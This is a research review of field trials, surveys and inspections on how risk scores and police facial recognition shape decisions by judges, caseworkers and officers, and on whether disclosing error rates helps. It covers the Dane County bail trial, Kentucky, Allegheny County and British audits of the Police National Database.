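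Learning from mistakes is harder in policing and war because people often never find out whether they were right. After an air strike, for example, it may be impossible to inspect the site. Supervisors could create some feedback by planting test cases, as Microsoft did with its altered verdicts. They might add lookalikes with known identities to a face-recognition operator's queue, or decoys to the footage that military analysts train on. Frequent tests would also make errors more common, and Sawyer and Hancock's results suggest that people would then catch a larger share of them. The miss rate measured this way could therefore be lower than the rate in ordinary work.

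## Field trials and natural experiments in criminal justice

Among settings close to policing, courts supply the best evidence on how risk scores affect real decisions. A court that frees a defendant before trial usually finds out whether the defendant returned and whether the police arrested them again. Judges also use the same kind of criminal records as custody officers, and their decisions have real consequences. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes a Kentucky man who could not pay bail of $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Sometimes researchers can choose at random which cases come with a score. Otherwise they look for a natural experiment, such as a new law that affects some cases but not similar ones.

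Nearly all of these studies tested whether a score or recommendation changed officials' decisions, but not what happens when officials also learn how often it is wrong.

### A randomised trial of a bail score

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports early results from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The trial used a tool called the Public Safety Assessment, which considers age and criminal history but not race or sex. It gives each defendant separate scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, plus a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A fixed formula turns these into a recommendation for either cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to go free, or a signature bond, which requires only a signed promise to return.

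Clerks calculated the scores for every case but gave the judge a printout only when the case number ended in an even digit. Prosecutors could not choose which group a case went into, because only the clerk who assigned the numbers knew which ones were next. With or without the printout, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family. The printout contained the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history they were based on, but no error rates.

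The early results cover 1,891 defendants. The judge chose a signature bond for 705 defendants in each group, or 75% of those without a printout and 74% of those with one. Imai and colleagues concluded that the scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards.

The printout slightly changed which defendants got which decision. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared each decision with the tool's recommendation. The two differed in 30% of cases when the judge could not see the recommendation and in 24% when the judge could. Since the number of signature bonds stayed the same, the printout must have made the judge more lenient with some defendants and harsher with others.

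It is harder to tell whether those changes were improvements, because nobody knows how a defendant who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. This is called the selective labels problem, and random assignment is one way around it. The table converts the counts from Imai and colleagues into rates per 1,000 defendants.

| Decision and result | Without the printout | With the printout |
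|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 224 | 213 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 524 | 531 |
| Cash bail | 252 | 256 |

If the aim is to prevent new crimes, a signature bond is a mistake for someone who then commits a crime, and the printout group had 11 fewer of these mistakes. Cash bail is a mistake for someone who would commit no crime on a signature bond. The number of such people per 1,000 defendants, N, is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. The judge gave signature bonds to 524 of them without the printout and 531 with it, and wrongly demanded cash from the remaining N − 524 and N − 531. The printout group therefore had 7 fewer mistakes of this kind, whatever the value of N.

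That is about 18 fewer mistakes per 1,000 cases, but a standard calculation from the same counts gives a margin of error of about 73 in either direction. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement. The trial is good evidence that the scores did not greatly change the judge's accuracy, but it was too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm.

Following the tool in every case would have led to significantly more mistakes about missed court dates and violent crime than the judge made, especially by demanding cash from people who would have stayed out of trouble. Ben-Michael and colleagues could not observe this directly, so they inferred it from the range of results that the data allowed. The tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, whereas the judge without a printout imposed it in 25%. Whether the tool is too harsh depends on the ratio of H to B. Imai and colleagues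 found its recommendations unnecessarily severe unless a new crime is considered harmful enough.

They also found hints that the printout made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men whom the tool rated as risky, with no substantial effect on racial differences. The early data included only 400 women, so the finding for women is tentative.

The trial's design could have affected its result. A judge who sees printouts in half of all cases may learn which facts the tool counts and start to weigh them in the other half too, which would make the two groups look more alike. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County records to simulate how design choices can change a trial's measured effect.

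### Kentucky's lenient recommendation

In Kentucky, a court officer phones a judge within 24 hours of an arrest, and the judge sets bail in a few minutes. In 2011 the officers used a checklist that gave, for example, seven points for another pending case and two for having no settled local address. A total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 or more high. The officers told judges only the risk level, not the total. In June of that year, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

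Because the points and bands stayed the same, Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. In the low and moderate bands, the share of defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%. There was no similar rise in the high band, which had no recommendation.

The law also required judges to consider the band, which some had previously ignored, and this could explain part of the rise. Albright estimates that judges already used the band in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the cases in which they had not, the recommendation still made release without money bail 30–40% more common among defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Release without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk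 factors, although judges learned nothing new about them from the "low risk" label.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation changed who would take the blame. The public can see a judge's mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a detained defendant would have behaved well. Suppose that a released defendant's crime would damage a judge's reputation four times as much as an unpopular detention, and that money bail always leads to detention. A judge who cared only about reputation would then set money bail whenever the risk was above 25%. If the legislature's recommendation halved the blame for a crime, the cut-off would rise to 50%, even though the defendant's risk had not changed.

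Judges may also have accepted the legislature's view that fewer people should be in jail, and the data fit that explanation too. Under either explanation, the words that accompany a score can change decisions without changing anyone's estimate of the risk. A warning on a face match could work the same way. An officer who already knows that matches are unreliable might still become more careful if the screen displays a rule against arresting someone on a match alone, because the officer would have no excuse for a wrongful arrest.

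US Immigration and Customs Enforcement's release rate fell by half after its software stopped recommending release, according to research by Hausman that Albright cites. The software's risk predictions changed at the same time, so the removal of the release recommendation may not have been the only cause.

Kentucky's law had much less effect on how many people were in jail than on bail decisions. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%, whereas full compliance would have raised it by 37 points. This 4-point rise is smaller than Albright's 15 points partly because many defendants with money bail pay it and go home, so changing the bail decision doesn't always change who is in jail. The median judge still overruled the recommendation about two thirds of the time. The Intercept (2020) describes research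 by Megan Stevenson which found that even the early gains had worn off by 2016. A trial of only a few months could therefore overstate the lasting effect of a new display.

The benefits also went disproportionately to white defendants. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises an earlier version of Albright's research, which found two causes. Judges overrode low and moderate ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and judges in whiter counties followed the recommendation more often.

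The county difference could produce a racial gap even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike. In a hypothetical example, two judges have 1,000 defendants each. One follows the recommendation 60% of the time in a county where 5% of defendants are Black, and the other follows it 40% of the time in a county where 30% are. Across both counties, 52% of white defendants but only 43% of Black defendants get the lenient decision. Error warnings on police software could produce a similar gap if officers in some districts paid more attention to them than officers in others. A force would need to compare districts as well as individual officers to find the cause.

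### Young defendants in Virginia

In 2002, Virginia introduced risk scores for people convicted of felonies. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded by giving longer sentences than before to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. The published version (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) reports no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

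This was partly because judges were systematically lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as likely to reoffend. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time, according to *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. Their leniency only partly offset the effect of the scores on young defendants. The Washington Informer reports that defendants under 23 were still 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison after the tool arrived, and their sentences were 12% longer relative to older defendants' sentences.

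A sentence depends on how much the offender is to blame as well as on the risk of reoffending. A judge may reasonably hold a 19-year-old less responsible than a 40-year-old while accepting that the 19-year-old is more likely to reoffend. A study that counted every departure from the score as an error would mislabel this leniency as algorithm aversion. Even a more accurate prediction of reoffending would not have accounted for blame. Telling these judges how much of the score came from the defendant's age might have helped them decide whether to count youth against someone.

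Many judges may not have known what the scores contained. The Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018) cites a survey in which only 29% of Virginia judges called themselves "very familiar" with the tool.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Software faults sometimes create natural experiments that ethics committees would not let researchers run on purpose. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, staff saw a score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about everyone involved in a report. If the software estimated a very high risk that a child would end up in care, staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

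The database wrongly returned zero for some of the software's inputs, so a family with a long history of contact with the authorities could look as if it had little or none. Most scores were still right or nearly right, and staff got no warning about the others. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done in 11,802 reports.

Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. Their choices seem sound, because over half of the investigations into reports scored too low led the county to provide services to the family, compared with 15% for the others. These figures cover only reports that staff investigated, so they can't show how many children staff missed.

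Staff were less successful when the fault made a score too high. They investigated 66% of all the reports that the software marked as needing a supervisor's approval to close, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. The difference suggests that staff did not follow the software blindly, but they still investigated more than half of the families it marked by mistake.

Staff could do this because, besides the score, they had the caller's account and access to the county's records, which still showed the correct history. Many had also done the job before the tool existed and knew how to read a file without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt whether newer staff would do as well. They also point out that the tool did not display its inputs. Showing them might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded staff that they did not need to check the records.

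The results don't prove that anyone noticed a wrong score. Someone who formed an opinion from the call and gave the score little weight would also have investigated more of the underestimated reports. But staff did not ignore the scores entirely. Before they had the tool, they investigated 58% of the reports that it would have classed as the most serious, and afterwards 71%.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing bad data, but it did not test disclosure, because nobody learned about the fault in time to act on it. The gap also affected only the software, so staff still had the correct information. A custody officer whose force holds no record of arrests elsewhere works from the same incomplete file that the risk tool uses, and so has no correct version to compare with the score. That officer needs a label saying "other forces not checked" more than the hotline staff did.

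Judges in Maryland were less able to correct for mistakes. Albright describes research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which found that when officials miscalculated sentencing recommendations by hand, the errors changed the sentences people received. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow those that were mistakenly too low for violent offences.

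### Designs that police trials could copy

A police force could not ethically give officers scores it knew to be wrong. The admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing at random between two models that were about equally accurate. The data rule out an effect on admission much larger than 1 percentage point from showing the higher score, but only about 5% of applicants got in, so even 1 point would have mattered to them. A force with two risk models could use the same method if it first checked that they were equally accurate for each group. It could also show some officers both scores, to test the effect of disclosing when the models disagree.

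The Dane County method would suit a trial of facial recognition searches. Investigators would receive the candidate list in every case, but would see the error rates and which records were missing only in cases with even numbers. Researchers could then compare how many investigators in each group went straight to an arrest, how many looked for corroboration first, and how many of the people they arrested turned out to be innocent.

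Such a trial would need about 25,000 cases to reduce the margin of error from 73 mistakes per 1,000 cases to 20, if its results varied as much as those in Dane County. British police run that many searches on the national database in a month, although only some of them produce a suspect.

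## Interviews and surveys of the people who use the systems

Court records show what officials decided, but researchers have to ask people or watch them at work to learn what they thought a score meant and what else they wanted to know. The following studies help identify what users misunderstand and what information they want. They can't show whether disclosing a system's limits changes decisions, because they did not compare people who saw those limits with people who didn't.

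### Users of the Police National Database

In 2026 the Home Office published a survey of 779 people who use the Police National Database. A face match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but roughly a third of respondents were wrong or unsure about this, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Nearly two thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year.

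These answers matter because the government relies on staff to catch the software's mistakes. When tests showed that the database's algorithm was sometimes more likely to wrongly include people from certain demographic groups, the Home Office cited the manual checks by operators and investigators.

The respondents made up 13% of eligible users, who therefore numbered about 6,000. In a random sample of this size, the true share of users who were wrong or unsure would probably be within about 3 percentage points of a third. But users chose whether to reply, and those who did may have known either more or less than the rest. If the other 87% were half as likely to be wrong or unsure, the share among all users would be about 19%, and if they were one and a half times as likely, it would be about 48%.

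The result also combines officers who were unsure with officers who were wrong. The two groups might behave differently, because an officer who is unsure may ask a colleague, while one who is wrong has no reason to. Some may have misunderstood the legal phrase "evidence of identification" but known that they shouldn't arrest anyone on a match alone. The result therefore doesn't show that a third of users would make such an arrest.

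The two headline figures also don't show that a lack of training caused the wrong answers. Just over a third of respondents recalled training, and they could in principle be the same people who got the question wrong. Others may have had training they don't recall, since a good course from three years ago may be easier to remember than an online module from last spring.

Investigators who receive matches from a database operator may know less than the operator does. Some less experienced investigators didn't always understand that a match needs corroboration, according to *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a press release from the police inspectorate HMICFRS.

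### Senior officials and intelligence from AI

Ministers and senior civil servants rarely see an AI system's output. They read an assessment by analysts who have combined that output with other sources. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for the government, commissioned the Alan Turing Institute to study what these readers need to know about AI's part in an assessment. Hughes and colleagues spoke to 30 people in interviews and focus groups, mostly analysts and other government staff. They then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed a fictional threat to an election, using made-up outputs from a plausible AI system.

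The officials examined the AI's conclusions much more closely than they normally would other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with a model whose reasoning nobody could interpret, and they wanted other sources to confirm its output. They trusted AI more to detect an event than to explain its cause. For instance, they might believe a program's finding that a thousand accounts had posted the same video, but not its conclusion that a foreign government was behind them. They considered AI output a good reason to start an investigation but not enough on its own to justify high-stakes action.

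The participants' technical knowledge varied widely. A minority asked how developers had trained and tested the model. These more expert participants led the conversation, which left others out of parts of it. One official who knew little about AI said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

Participants in the research generally agreed that most final reports need only mention that analysts used AI, because the analysts are responsible for taking its error rates into account. One analyst said that a report had gone wrong if it required any skill or interpretation from the reader. Some participants also worried that a detailed description of a tool would make readers give it too much weight.

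Hughes and colleagues propose layered reports, written in plain language with a technical annex on request, which are a compromise between these views. However, readers have to know what to ask for, and the official who felt unable to decide is probably the least likely to request an annex on error rates. They also recommend short expert briefings just before high-stakes meetings, which would help more, although these would be optional too.

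The study also calls for guidance on when a report should mention AI. A simple test would be whether the conclusion would still hold if the AI's output were wrong. It probably would if software only helped an analyst find a document that the analyst then read. But if the main evidence of an attack is the software's classification of an image, the conclusion would not hold, so the report should mention the AI.

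Hughes and colleagues recommend a formal accreditation scheme that sets minimum standards for robustness, security and transparency and records each system's biases. Each organisation would then separately approve a system for a particular problem, since a model that works well on one task may fail on another. Accreditation would probably make officials more willing to use AI, just as the West Point cadets were more willing when told that a system had been extensively tested, but it helps only if accredited systems are more accurate.

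Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this the government has adopted. Hughes and colleagues could not discuss how widely assessment bodies already used AI because their study was unclassified. In March 2025 PHIA published guidance on the probability yardstick and common standards that require assessments to be clear, comprehensive and auditable (PHIA, 2025). These are general rules for intelligence analysis, which the study had treated as the starting point for separate guidance on AI. Publishing them doesn't amount to adopting the study's proposals for accreditation or briefings.

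The exercise has other limits. It involved one invented case and had no comparison group, and the officials knew that researchers were watching. The study excluded tactical decisions and warrant applications, so its findings may not apply to a police officer or a commander with minutes to decide.

### Police, prosecutors and oversight bodies

For *The Use of Probabilistic AI in Law Enforcement*, Lawal, Kotsoglou and colleagues (2026) interviewed barristers and people from policing, prosecution, government, oversight bodies and technology companies in England and Wales. The work is part of PROBabLE Futures, a research project led by Northumbria University. The university reports that AI was already useful for tasks such as transcription, redaction and crime analysis, provided it was carefully designed for a clear problem and properly evaluated, but that the human in the loop often existed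 "in name only", which gave people a false sense of assurance.

Another risk that came up in the interviews is that people stop checking a tool as it approaches perfect accuracy. Suppose software is right 90% of the time and an officer catches 80% of its mistakes, which leaves two mistakes in every 100 cases. If an upgrade makes the software right 98% of the time and the officer stops checking, two mistakes still remain, so the upgrade saves time but does not make the results more accurate.

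This complicates a prediction by Hughes and colleagues that officials will need less assurance as they get used to AI. Officials could get used to a system because it has a good record, or simply because they see the same screen every day.

The interviews can't show how often checks fail. *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues, 2025), an interim paper, drew on 16 interviews, nine of them with police officers from seven of the 43 territorial forces. Some of the people approached refused or withdrew. Forces proud of their safeguards may have been more willing to talk, in which case safeguards in other forces could be weaker.

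The project has had some influence on policy. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, has published the project's checklist for responsible AI and circulated it to all UK forces, according to Responsible AI UK's *PROBabLE Futures*. This does not show that officers use the checklist or that it changes what they do.

### How one tool feeds another

Of the 70 tools on the project's map, 27 are in active use. Taka and colleagues classify each tool by its input, its output and whether it performs analysis (recognising or converting existing material), synthesis (combining data to make a prediction) or generation (creating new content). A transcription tool is labelled "Analysis (audio → text)", and a tool that summarises documents is labelled "Generation (prompt, text → text)". A force could connect the two to summarise its transcripts.

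The table shows three chains that Taka and colleagues describe, with invented examples of what could go wrong.

| First tool | Second tool | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribes a recording | Translates the transcript | A misheard name becomes a different person's name in fluent English |
| Transcribes a recording | Summarises the transcript | The summary attributes a threat to the wrong speaker |
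| Extracts hate speech topics from text | Adds them to a profile of an offender | The profile counts a slur that the person was quoting in a complaint |

The classification can show where a tool's answer might go next, but not whether the uncertainty is passed on with the answer. For example, it lists the output of a voice comparison tool as "yes or no", although such software usually calculates a probability. To show what is disclosed, the classification would also need to record, for each connection, whether the second tool or the person using it receives the first tool's probability.

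An AI tool used in one organisation can also create work in another. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which Hertfordshire Constabulary used language models to write witness statements. The tool saved time for the officers who took the statements but made more work for disclosure officers and prosecutors, who had to disclose every version the officers had produced with it. A survey of only the officers who took the statements would have made the trial look like a clear success.

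In Statewatch's *England and Wales*, Taka said that generative AI could accidentally add content to a witness statement and make a weak case appear stronger, so that a suspect is charged when the right outcome was no further action. A prosecutor can't detect the added content from the polished statement. Linking the statement to the recording and highlighting the software's additions would be more useful than a general warning that AI makes mistakes.

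In *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026) extend this kind of analysis to 15 police tasks that language models could perform. They identify 17 risks and give over 40 examples of how these could affect a case's progress. The examples illustrate possible harm and are not a count of actual errors.

### Officers who ignore or obstruct the software

Ethnographers watch people work for long periods, so they can notice habits that people wouldn't mention in a survey. *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (Brayne and Christin, 2021) draws on ethnographic fieldwork in a large American police department and a midsized criminal court. Managers in both places presented predictive software as more objective and efficient than human judgement. Many of the people expected to use it feared that it would devalue their skills and let managers watch them more closely.

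They resisted the software through foot-dragging, which meant ignoring it or making little use of it, and data obfuscation, which meant blocking or distorting the information it collected. Brayne and Christin conclude that people still used discretion, but the software moved it to less visible parts of the organisation, where it was harder to hold anyone to account.

Ignoring a score for these reasons is different from spotting a mistake in it. An officer who resents being tracked may ignore good and bad forecasts alike. Showing a more accurate error rate would not change that, and could even give the officer an excuse to ignore them. Obfuscation also creates missing data. If officers switch off their location trackers in some streets, the records will understate how much time they spend there, and analysts who use those records to judge the software will reach the wrong conclusion.

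The fieldwork covered two American organisations and older predictive tools, and it did not measure whether resistance led to better decisions. It is good evidence that people can work around a system that officially guides them, but it does not show how many do.

### More information, less, or a different kind

Most users in these accounts seem to need a different kind of information, not just more or less of it. Database users who don't know the legal status of a match need one clear rule. A fixed sentence such as "Not evidence of identification: corroborate before any arrest" could correct that misunderstanding, though it can't distinguish a strong match from a weak one. Senior officials mostly wanted confirmation from other sources and someone who could answer questions, and only a few wanted technical detail. Prosecutors need to know what the software changed.

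Security analysts showed a similar preference in the earlier study of their questions to GPT-4, where they seldom asked for a verdict. But the experiment with Colombian police captains showed that giving users the right kind of information is not always enough.

Some users want to limit the software's role instead. Participants at a PROBabLE Futures event agreed that AI works best for triage, helping people find what matters in hours of video or thousands of emails, and should not make the final judgement. Northumbria University reports that participants compared AI to a police dog. The comparison works less well for material the software doesn't pick out, because an officer examines only the items it does. If nobody watches the footage that the software ranks last, the software has in effect made the final decision about it. Users would need to know how often the software misses something,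 which someone would have to measure by checking a random sample of the rejected footage.

### Why stated caution is weak evidence of cautious action

An officer who tells a researcher "I would always check" has no queue of cases waiting, can easily promise to take more time, and knows which answer the force expects. Even a sincere answer may not predict behaviour. For example, the clinicians who left conditions untreated when the AI withheld its predictions had all confirmed that a withheld prediction was not evidence for or against a condition.

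Whether people follow a rule also depends on more than knowing it. Suppose officers who know that a match needs corroboration handle 200 matches and skip corroboration for 10% of them because of workload, while officers who don't know the rule handle 100 matches and skip it for 30%. There will be 50 lapses. Teaching everyone the rule would reduce them to 30 at best, so more than half of the lapses would remain even though a survey would find that every officer knew the rule.

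The caution people express can also be excessive. The officials in the election exercise faced no consequences for asking for more evidence, but in a real emergency the delay might let an attack succeed. A 70% probability from an AI system justifies action as much as one from a human source, if the grounds are equally sound. Officials may have good reason to doubt that an unfamiliar system's 70% is calibrated, but if they object only because it came from AI, they could ignore a warning they would have accepted from a person.

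Studies would provide better evidence if they recorded both what people say and what they do. The West Point experiment measured cadets' attitudes to AI and whether they changed their answers under time pressure. A police force could ask investigators what a face match means, then check their case files for arrests made without independent evidence. If investigators who answered correctly made such arrests as often as those who didn't, the force would need to look at workload and supervision before paying for more training.

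## Inspections and audits of police facial recognition

Since 2025, several inspectors and auditors in Britain have examined how police carried out real facial recognition searches. Their reviews can show what investigators did with face matches, which a survey of how well they understand matches cannot. The reviews also show how institutions respond to known bias, because police chiefs learned in 2024 that the Police National Database's face-matching software made more mistakes about some groups than others. None of the reviews compared officers who saw the software's error rates with officers who didn't, so they did not measure the effect of disclosing those rates.

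### The laboratory's test

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the Cognitec algorithm that the database uses. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, photographed 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. It combined their pictures with about 180,000 real custody images, divided equally among Asian, Black and white women and men. It then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose pictures were in this test set and 3,914 for volunteers whose pictures it had left out.

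With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three searches for volunteers who were in the database. The laboratory also measured how often, at each of five thresholds, a search for someone who was not in it still returned somebody.

| Person in the picture | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0% |
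| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0% |
| *Searches that found a person who was in the database* | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. Almost all the errors for Black people concerned women, so the 5.5% figure does not show the large difference between Black women and Black men.

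A threshold of 0.90 removed the false matches, but the software then missed 17% of the Black men who were in the database and only 1% of the Asian men. At 0.85 both problems were small. Searches for Black women who were not in the database still returned a false match 1.2% of the time, compared with never for white women, but the laboratory judged the differences at this threshold too small to be statistically significant. A finding of "no significant bias" can therefore mean that a test produced too few errors to show whether the software was biased.

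The test's percentages do not carry over directly to police work. The pictures were clear, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and the laboratory did not test whether human operators would catch the mistakes. The real database is also about 100 times larger, so searches at the same threshold should produce more false matches for everyone.

Its mix of people also differs from the test's. If its 19 million images follow the arrest figures that the laboratory cites, about 190,000 show Black women and 2.5 million show white women, compared with 30,000 of each in the test. A picture of a white woman would be compared with over 80 times as many white women's faces as in the test, but a picture of a Black woman with only about six times as many Black women's faces. The gap between the two groups may therefore be narrower in practice than in the table.

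The laboratory also concludes that the mix of people police search for can affect who ends up on candidate lists more than the algorithm's bias does. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false candidates when the laboratory gave each group equal weight. When it weighted searches by arrest numbers, their share fell to 9%, while white men's rose from 4% to 29%. An individual search using a picture of a Black woman is still more likely to produce a false match, whatever the overall mix.

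### A threshold raised and lowered

The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces, have refused to say which threshold the police use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test states that the software found the right person in over 99% of searches at the police setting. In the laboratory's results, that happened only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, which suggests that the police threshold is in that range. The same summary describes the bias as affecting "a limited set of circumstances", but when the software searched for Black women who were not in the test database, it returned a false match in one search in ten at 0.80 and seven in ten at 0.70.

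Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reconstruct the dispute from the council's documents. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and the council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced it. The share of searches that produced a potential match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. Biometric Update's summary of the later inspection dates both the announcement of the higher threshold and its reversal to November 2024.

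Chief Constable Amanda Blakeman, the council's lead on the database, told DESIblitz that it had gone back "to best protect the public from those who could cause harm". Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition, objected, telling Wilding and Boffey that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights".

Neither side could show how many correct identifications the higher threshold had prevented. Out of every 100 searches, 42 no longer produced a candidate. If only two of those 42 searches had previously returned the culprit, the police lost little and spared many innocent people from suspicion, but if 20 had, the change let many offenders go unidentified. In the laboratory, even raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only 8% of true matches, which suggests that many of the missing leads were false. But true matches also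 score lower when CCTV pictures are blurred, so the real loss was probably greater than 8%.

When the threshold was briefly raised, forces could have settled this by following up a sample of the matches that the higher threshold removed and counting how many were right. However, according to Biometric Update, inspectors found that forces often lacked the information to judge how much these searches contributed to investigations.

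A low threshold is easier to defend if a match only leads police to check files they already hold. The case for returning to it therefore depended on investigators treating a match as a weak lead.

### What the police and the regulator did next

Blakeman said the council had reissued and promoted training and guidance after learning of the bias, and that these safeguards protected the public. The Home Office's summary also describes reminders to users, but no change to what they see beside a match. These reminders may not have reached everyone, since most database users in the 2026 survey couldn't recall any recent training on facial recognition.

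The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in Britain, learned about the bias more than a year after police chiefs did, so it could not check during that time whether forces had dealt with it. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (5 December 2025) says the office heard only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. Deputy Commissioner Emily Keaney called this "disappointing" and asked for urgent clarity.

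The Home Office's longer-term response was to buy an algorithm from another company, Idemia. The Home Office reports that this algorithm can search accurately at settings with no significant demographic variation. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that error rates for the worst-affected group also fell over successive versions of Cognitec's software. Part of the bias therefore came from using old software, and warning officers would not have fixed it.

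### What inspectors found in 2026

In November 2025, Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine these searches. Its inspectors visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in spring 2026 and published their report in November 2026.

HMICFRS concluded that searching stored images can be a "valuable and proportionate investigative tool" where police use it appropriately, partly because it reduces the need to publish suspects' pictures. A public appeal can expose an innocent person to neighbours and employers, so a database search is sometimes less intrusive. Searches can also be faster. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifications typically took minutes instead of about fourteen days. It also describes how the force searched CCTV images from a bus and arrested Craig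 Walters, who later received a life sentence, within 48 hours of an attack on a woman.

Such cases show that a search can help to catch a dangerous offender, but not how often it does. Biometric Update reports that forces generally "couldn't clearly show performance improvements" from using the technology.

Inspectors also found that the human checks sometimes failed. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes their finding that experienced investigators generally understood the need for corroboration. Some others didn't know that a match is intelligence and not evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied on a match too heavily and took inappropriate action. Less experienced investigators tended to understand the tool less, and Biometric Update reports that they were also more likely to request a search.

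Some users searched with unsuitable pictures. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) mentions blurred images and images with several faces. Extra faces can cause errors by the software as well as the operator. Even in the National Physical Laboratory's test, a small face in the background of a picture caused a false recognition.

The database also contained custody images that forces should have deleted, so a search can return the people in them as candidates for crimes they had nothing to do with. Showing the age of an image on screen would not fix this, because the search should not have included the image at all.

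The findings show that these failures happen, but not how often, because "a small number of cases" is given without a total. Inspectors also could not establish with certainty whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. The police chiefs' documents recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from database searches as of November 2025, but that is weak reassurance because, as the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch notes, inspectors found that forces were not recording how they used the technology.

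### What an audit can find

National rules require each force to audit 1% of its facial search records. LBC gives the results for England and Wales:

| Result | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number | 2 |
| Audited more than required | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor without access to the database | 2 |
| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

Only 12 of the 43 forces had shown that they met the rule. Some of the 22 may have done the work without reporting it properly.

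The rule also works better for large forces than for small ones. If officers mishandle one search in 20, a force with 25,000 searches a year would audit 250 and find about a dozen mishandled ones, enough to estimate the rate to within about 3 percentage points. A force with 900 searches would audit nine and have a 63% chance of finding no mishandled searches. Small forces would learn more if the rule set a minimum number of records to audit instead of a percentage.

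With complete records, an auditor can check whether the picture was suitable, whether anyone noted corroborating evidence and if that evidence came before the arrest. The auditor will find it much harder to tell whether the officer weighed the evidence or had already decided and filled in the form afterwards. The records also can't show what the same officer would have done after seeing the error rate for the suspect's group. Finding that out requires a randomised trial like the one in Dane County.

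It is also hard to tell whether bias caused a particular arrest, because a fairer algorithm might have picked out the same person. Forces could partly check this by taking searches that led to a wrongful arrest and rerunning them with the higher threshold or the new algorithm, to see whether the innocent person still appeared. They would need to have kept the original picture and a record of how the case ended.

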